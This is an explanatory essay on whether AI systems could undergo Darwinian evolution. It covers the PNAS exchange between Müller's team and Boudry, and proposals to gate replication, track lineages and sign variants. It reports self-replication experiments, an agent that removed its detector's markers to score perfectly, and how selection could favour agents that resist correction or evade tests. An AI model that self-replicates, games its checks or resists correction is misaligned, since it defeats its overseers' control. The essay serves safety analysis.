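In the July incident, methods varied and spread among AI agents without anyone planning it. Scientists were already arguing about whether AI in general is becoming able to evolve. *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. Viktor Müller, who studies how viruses evolve, wrote it with the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. Boudry replied in the same journal, and the exchange produced several proposals for keeping AI systems from forming lineages.

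### What makes an AI evolvable

Müller and colleagues call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. A chatbot trained once by a fixed method doesn't fit this definition, even if a company runs millions of copies. An agent comes closer if it can rewrite its tools, change how it learns and decide where its next copy runs, and if the copy inherits those changes.

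Many of Müller and colleagues' examples come from breeder settings, where people choose what to select for. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper, mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which use evolutionary methods to improve prompts. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Müller and colleagues think such breeding is less likely to end in catastrophe than an ecosystem setting, where they regard selfish behaviour as the default. Their evidence for this comes mostly from biology and artificial-life systems such as Tierra.

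They also think AI could become dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that people and AI systems depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually take what people need.

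These examples show that a replicator can cause great harm without being clever. But microbes had enormous populations and a very long time, and nobody was trying to stop them. There would be far fewer AI copies, and people could change the copies' environment within days.

### Borrowing parts, as bacteria do

A bacterium can become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene from an unrelated strain, without waiting for a chance mutation. Müller and colleagues expect evolvable AI to do something similar with software. A language model could work out what function it needs to survive or replicate, find public code that provides it, and add that code to itself. They also compare this to cancer, which takes over developmental programs already in the patient's genome.

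People can also move a trait to another lineage in one step by transferring weights, either with an adapter or by merging models. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes what a model does. In a common design, the adapter leaves a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million numbers) unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. The thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Merging combines models, for instance by averaging the weights of two versions of the same original.

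This exchange is limited because an adapter generally works only with the model it was made for, and averaging two unrelated models usually produces nonsense. Text and code transfer more easily between models, though even a good scaffold can do worse on a different model. People also do nearly all the exchanging at present, since someone has to upload an adapter and someone else has to choose it. The comparison with bacteria is a good reason to expect traits to spread quickly, but not to expect them to spread against people's wishes.

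### A major transition in evolution?

Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith made the idea of major transitions famous in a 1995 book. In a major transition, life changes how it stores and passes on information, or units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Animals and plants arose this way from single cells, and the complex cell arose from an ancient merger of microbes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years.

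Müller and colleagues see early signs of another major transition in evolution. AI systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merges offer a new form of heredity, and teams of agents are starting to work as single units. They also name two thresholds that AI has not crossed. AI systems still depend on people to maintain them, and companies' deployment policies limit open-ended evolution. Self-maintenance looks much harder to achieve than open-ended evolution, since a population of AI systems would need to run power stations and chip factories to fully maintain itself.

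The biologist Rob Brooks, who wrote the Open Forum article, finds the parallels interesting but says the same trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition such as the origin of the cell. That seems right, but the label matters less than the attention it received might suggest, because a worm that infects a million devices would be a serious problem whether or not biologists later classed it as a major transition.

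### Boudry's letter

Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but in a letter published in July he argues that Müller and colleagues overstated how close it is. The letter condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, in which he gives his reasons in full. Quillette published a version of the essay in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose its benchmarks and so still determined which agents had successors. He is right about that system, but his argument applies less well to newer systems that evolve their own tests.

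They had also argued that Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication assumes central control, which doesn't exist for open-weight models. Anyone can copy and alter these models, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Medieval farmers also bred their crops through countless separate decisions, often without realizing it. He thinks breeders who want different things are less likely to converge on one selfish type of AI.

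The original paper answers that selection happens at several stages. A company may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry agrees that this could do harm but attributes the harm to human intentions, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive. The GPT-4o update fits his account less well. OpenAI wanted users to come back, but it got a model that flattered them, which it had not intended and soon withdrew. Breeders can produce traits they don't want even without blind selection.

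The most important disagreement about breeding concerns intelligence. Farmers select cows for milk, and giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape. Müller and colleagues argue that developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which could close the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control. Boudry points to chess computers, which people have bred for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control.

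A hypothetical company has 100 versions of an agent, 10 of which resist correction, and keeps the 50 most capable. If resistance is unrelated to capability, about 5 of the 50 will resist, so their share stays at 10%. If the same skills help with both, 8 of the 10 might be among those kept, raising their share to 16%. If the company also tests for resistance and finds and removes half of those 8, 4 of the remaining 46 will resist, or 8.7%.

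The outcome therefore depends on the tests and on how closely the skills needed for useful work are linked to those needed for escape. For a chess program there is no link, because it can only output moves. For an agent with a command line there probably is one, since breaking into servers and installing software are useful both for security work and for escaping. Boudry would rightly say that being able to escape doesn't imply a motive to do so. But even if few agents have the motive, selection can still favor them if they are better at getting past the tests.

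### The authors' reply

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's best argument in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) is about testing. They expect people to judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, or "phenotype", because nobody will be able to tell from a system's internals what it would do. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare disasters. If an agent causes a disaster once in a million tasks, a test with 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A million copies each doing ten tasks a day would then cause about ten disasters a day.

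In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the reply, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk", but repeats his earlier point that breeders long managed without knowing genetics. The comparison is weak here because a rare defect that a breeder overlooks affects a few dogs, while one that a developer overlooks ships in every copy at once.

On how near evolvable AI is, the reply cites two of the copying studies, by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues. Pan's team reported agents that copied themselves without being told to. The reply describes the self-copying in Air's study as unauthorized, but the researchers had instructed the agents to break in and replicate. The most successful agent in that study installed another company's model rather than a copy of itself. Müller and colleagues accept that none of this copying resulted from evolution, but they say it makes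 the move to an ecosystem possible.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks autonomous replication is far off, but it doesn't address Boudry's main point that people still decide which AI systems have successors. Neither copying study measured heritable differences between copies, so neither can show how near evolution is. The reply also doesn't address chess computers or the argument about many breeders.

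The two sides address different questions about deception. According to the reply, deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and could help them gain the ability to replicate. Boudry responds that an animal's deception serves its own reproduction, whereas a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on fooling anyone. His point holds for a chatbot if nobody uses its answers to choose the next version. But in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent removed the markers its detector relied on, and the resulting perfect score improved its chances of becoming a parent of later agents.

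Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle. They think that when some experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID caused far more often. In their reply, Müller and colleagues quote the 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the principle, which calls only for "cost-effective measures", a weaker demand than their own.

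The dispute over how soon evolvable AI could arrive matters more for burdensome measures, such as restricting open-weight models, than for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry supports the ban, since hardly anyone has a good reason to release such an agent.

In the original paper, the authors asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has been domesticated throughout. The authors agree about the virus but say they meant that people knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have regulated them better. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. The comparison therefore has little value as a forecast.

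Boudry also expects escaped AI to lead to a long arms race, as computer viruses have, and not to human extinction, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This argument applies as long as AI systems need people to run the power stations, but a replicator that only competes with people for resources doesn't depend on their survival. Boudry mentions an exception, the large animals that humans drove to extinction.

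### People and AI as one evolutionary individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), two other biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, argue that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination, without AI replacing people. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes the division of labour they imagine, in which humans provide energy and reproduction and AI handles information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in people's reliance on it for memory and decisions.

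Selection could act on such pairs only if the pairs met Lewontin's conditions. Heredity is the difficult one, because children don't inherit their parents' chatbots. Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that they could if the AI on parents' devices were copied to their children's. Families would then differ in their AI as well as in their genes, and some combinations might leave more descendants. Rainey has since considered more generally how something a lineage produces, such as a tool, could become part of a new kind of individual. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, this requires the tool to enter a parent–offspring system along with its makers.

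If an AI could reproduce only through its family, selection would favour AI that helped the family have children. This is more reassuring than competition between the AI and the family, but only partly, because having many children isn't the same as living well. Hochberg points out that many of the major evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy.

Timing is a serious obstacle, because AI generations can be much shorter than human ones. Unless something stopped the AI from spreading between families, selection on AI alone would go through thousands of rounds before selection on families finished one. Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative, and it makes more sense as a possible long-term outcome than as a rival forecast for the next decade.

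### Gating replication

Müller and colleagues' first remedy is to require a person's approval before an AI system deploys or hosts a copy of itself. This acts on differential fitness, one of Lewontin's three conditions. A variant that nobody approves leaves no copies, so people decide which variants succeed, which turns an ecosystem setting into a breeder setting. Developers could enforce the rule on their own models, and cloud companies could enforce it on rented hardware by checking who is behind each account. They also recommend licences, which would require government action.

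A rule requiring approval for copying would have to define what counts as a copy. AI companies start and stop enormous numbers of instances every day, and many agents routinely start helper agents, so nobody could approve each one. A workable rule would probably require approval only when a system starts running on hardware that its owner doesn't control, or stays running after its task has ended.

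Open-weight models are the biggest problem for this remedy. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can delete any approval step from the scaffold, so approval has to be enforced through the hardware instead. Cloud companies can refuse to rent processors, but nobody checks what runs on hijacked devices such as TV boxes.

Szathmáry's institute says that control must be "absolute and complete", because imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that imperfect control selects for escape. But it can still work if it eliminates the population before a resistant variant appears.

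Suppose 1,000 copies are loose and each makes an average of 0.8 new copies before defenders remove it. The population dies out after making about 4,000 more copies. If one new copy in 100,000 has a heritable way of evading removal, the chance that at least one such copy appears is about 4%. If weaker defences let each copy make an average of 0.98 new ones, the population still dies out, but only after making about 49,000 more copies, and the chance rises to 39%. Partial control therefore reduces the risk, and fast removal reduces it much more than slow removal does.

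### Treating adapters and merged models as hereditary material

Müller and colleagues also want to control heredity, the second condition they target. They propose that people record where adapters and merged models came from and review them before use, much as plant breeders keep pedigrees. The record would let people find every descendant of a model that turned out to be dangerous, though it wouldn't stop traits from passing on. It would also let people track each line of descent in AI, the remedy that worked for Ofria in Avida.

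Developers could keep such records for their own products. The websites that host models and adapters are the natural enforcers for everyone else's, but they would have trouble verifying uploads. A checksum can't link a copy to its original once someone has changed a single weight. Comparing the weights directly works better, because a slightly retrained model usually stays close to its original. That comparison fails if someone trains a new model on the old one's answers, which passes on some of its traits without copying any weights.

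Pedigrees would be most useful for open-weight models, which have the most descendants, but they would be hard to keep complete because most people who alter these models have no duty to report it. Even if criminals' versions were mostly missing, fairly complete records from honest users would still help against traits that spread by accident.

### Changing what selection favours

Another proposal, from Müller and colleagues, is to use routine tests to put deceptive variants at a disadvantage. Like gating, this acts on differential fitness, but it does not restrict copying or require approval for each copy. It resembles Bostrom's suggestion of using taxes to change the conditions of selection.

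Boudry thinks the market already does some of this. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it and selects against the behaviour in the next release. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time.

Higher scores on such tests could mean that models are becoming safer or that they are becoming better at recognizing tests, as Ofria's programs did in Avida. Companies can distinguish the two only by checking how models behave in real use, which they can do on their own servers.

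With open-weight models, each user decides what to select for, and some will want models that deceive. How the original models are built still matters, because most people start from a few popular ones and change little. Harmful variants have less of an advantage if the sites and benchmarks people use to choose models also report how honest the models are.

### Rana and Singh's thresholds

Rana and Singh (2026), two researchers in India, found the PNAS paper persuasive but hard to enforce. Their paper, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argues that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. They want developers to assess a whole agentic system, not just its model, for five properties. They cite Continual Harness, the scaffold that rewrote itself while playing Pokémon, as one reason for urgency. The table applies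 their list to two systems from the 2025 and 2026 experiments.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Guan and colleagues' worm |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates or starts new instances by itself | No, a surrounding program makes each child | Yes |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes, its code | Yes, its code and, in one run, passwords |
| Has ways to produce variation | Yes, agents rewrite their own code | Sometimes, by editing its own code |
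| Is under selection | Yes, by benchmark score | Possibly, but nobody measured it |
| Has access to other systems | Only a command line in an isolated environment | Yes, within an isolated network |

Three of the properties correspond to heredity, variation and differential fitness. The other two, replication and access, determine whether a system could keep meeting those conditions without people. The table suggests that which properties a system has matters more than how many. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves but can't spread, and the worm spreads but hardly evolves. A system that both evolved and spread would be a new kind of danger, and researchers have already built all of its parts.

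Rana and Singh would make developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records that cover prompts, memories and tool libraries as well as weights. They would also attach conditions to release:

- The agent can't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant carries a digital signature that its developer can revoke.
- The agent runs in an isolated environment, and an independent log records its high-risk actions.
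- The agent passes shutdown tests, set in advance, in unfamiliar conditions.

Under the signature proposal, the developer signs each approved variant with a secret key, and a machine checks the signature before running it. If an agent rewrites itself, its signature no longer matches and the new version can't run until someone signs it, which prevents unapproved changes from being inherited. If a signed variant turns out to be harmful, the developer revokes its signature, which reduces its fitness to zero on every machine that checks signatures.

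But it only works on machines that check. The owner of an open-weight model can run the model on a machine that doesn't, and a worm would avoid machines that do. Rana and Singh leave enforcement to future audit standards, but auditors who can inspect a company still have no way to inspect an anonymous download.

The thresholds are mostly prohibitions without numbers. A useful number would be the average number of working copies each copy makes without human approval. If it is below one, a lineage dies out. Evaluators could estimate it by combining success rates like Palisade's with realistic assumptions about how many times a copy tries to replicate before defenders remove it.

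### Hendrycks on objectives, internal safety and institutions

Hendrycks's 2023 paper also ended with remedies, but they rely less on controlling copies and more on shaping the AI systems themselves. He proposed designing agents' objectives carefully, building in constraints on their actions, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

Better objectives affect variation, because they change which kinds of agents exist in the first place. They also protect heredity if agents preserve good objectives when they modify themselves. But developers would have to build in these objectives, and by Hendrycks's own argument about side-constraints, competition pressures them to do it badly. Good objectives therefore need another measure to keep them from being a competitive disadvantage.

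Internal safety matters most where tests of behaviour fail. If researchers could read an agent's intentions from its weights, they could remove selfishness that no test had revealed. This would strengthen correction, the last term in the Price equation, and take away the advantage of hiding selfishness. Reading intentions directly is also the obvious answer to the worry that people can judge AI only by its behaviour. Müller and colleagues call for more research on internal safety, but current methods can't read intentions reliably.

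Institutions act on differential fitness by punishing companies or agents that gain from harming others. Governments would do most of the enforcement, and they would have to cooperate because one country's strict rules could help another country's companies. AI systems might do some of it too. Boudry expects people to need docile AI to hunt down feral AI.

Open weights weaken the first two proposals more than the third. Anyone with the weights and some training data can change a model's objectives or remove its constraints, often cheaply. A law against releasing self-replicating agents can still be enforced against the person who releases one, if the police can identify them.

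### The Beijing red line

Leading scientists proposed a ban on self-copying two years before the PNAS dispute. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meeting in Beijing, issued its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Their first red line rules out any AI that could copy or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

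The wording forbids a model's ability to copy itself as well as the act. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of machines in four countries after a single prompt. A person had approved that experiment, but the model needed no further human help and would have had the same ability without the approval. On a literal reading, open-weight models have already crossed this line, and no developer can undo that because the files are public.

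To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to bar countries with inadequate rules from world markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials who met the group were enthusiastic about the statement. The statement is still a nonbinding proposal.

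### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's first safety framework treated replication as part of "Model Autonomy", one of the risks it tracked most closely. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, split that risk. It kept self-improvement in the Tracked Categories, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and requires safeguards. It moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to the Research Categories, whose risks OpenAI promises to study further and may later move to the Tracked Categories.

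OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said its account of how replication would cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, was not yet mature enough. Its definition of the replication category also excludes replication that relies on tracked abilities. A model that spreads by breaking into servers would therefore probably still come under the cybersecurity rules, which do have thresholds, despite the change of label.

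Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it isn't enough for a company to defend against the dangers it can describe in detail, especially when the danger is autonomous replication. Another critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new research categories seemed good. OpenAI's reason was more convincing in April 2025 than it is now, because Palisade and other groups have since shown that replication can be measured, which was one of the criteria.

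Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, the company would have to apply stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, if a model succeeded at more than half of a set of tasks. These were steps towards autonomous replication that would take an expert two to eight hours. The second version, in October 2024, dropped this trigger. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the change, found little left about replication except a note in brackets that it may warrant attention. The policy had also replaced references to "containment", which covers a model copying itself out, with references only to "security" against theft. Good security makes both harder, but a model, unlike a thief, starts inside the company's computers.

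Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the third version, released in February 2026, relies more on published safety goals and risk reports than the old policy, which tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause development. In its list of versions, Anthropic (2026) calls this a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't mention replication. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it.

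Both companies wrote these rules for themselves and can change them. The rules cover only each company's own models, so they would not have applied to the Qwen models that copied their own weights in Palisade's tests.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies. Its Recital 110, which explains the law's purpose, lists models that copy themselves among the possible sources of "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet their duties under the Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess several risks, including loss of human control, and keep them at an acceptable level. The code therefore leads these companies to consider replication as part of a broader risk, but it doesn't ban models that can replicate.

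The Act doesn't exempt open-weight models from the rules on systemic risk, but many small ones fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations above which it presumes such risk. The best self-copying model in Palisade's tests had 27 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token of training text, a model of that size would reach the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, more than developers are known to have used for most such models. Regulators can designate models below the threshold, but a rule based on the amount of computation used in training is poorly suited to a danger that grows as models become small enough to run almost anywhere.

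### Did companies relax their rules as the ability grew?

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* claims that Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their rules on replication during the same twelve months in which the success rates Palisade reported rose sharply, in "near-perfect lockstep".

The companies did loosen their rules, but mostly before those twelve months. Anthropic replaced its trigger with a weaker "checkpoint" in October 2024, and OpenAI reclassified replication in April 2025. Claude Opus 4, the model with the 6% success rate, also came out before the period, in May 2025. Only the third version of Anthropic's rules, from February 2026, falls within it, more than a year after the trigger was replaced.

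The article's curve of rising ability is also unreliable. The curve shows a success rate of about 40% in late 2025, but Palisade measured 16% for Claude Opus 4.5, the Claude model between the two. The article's 81% figure is for installing another company's model on a weak server, as the article later explains.

The dates fit better with companies deciding that replication was not an urgent danger while models were still bad at it than with companies relaxing their rules because their models had begun to replicate. The remaining criticism is that Anthropic revised its thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons between February and May 2026, but announced no new threshold for replication in its notes on those updates.
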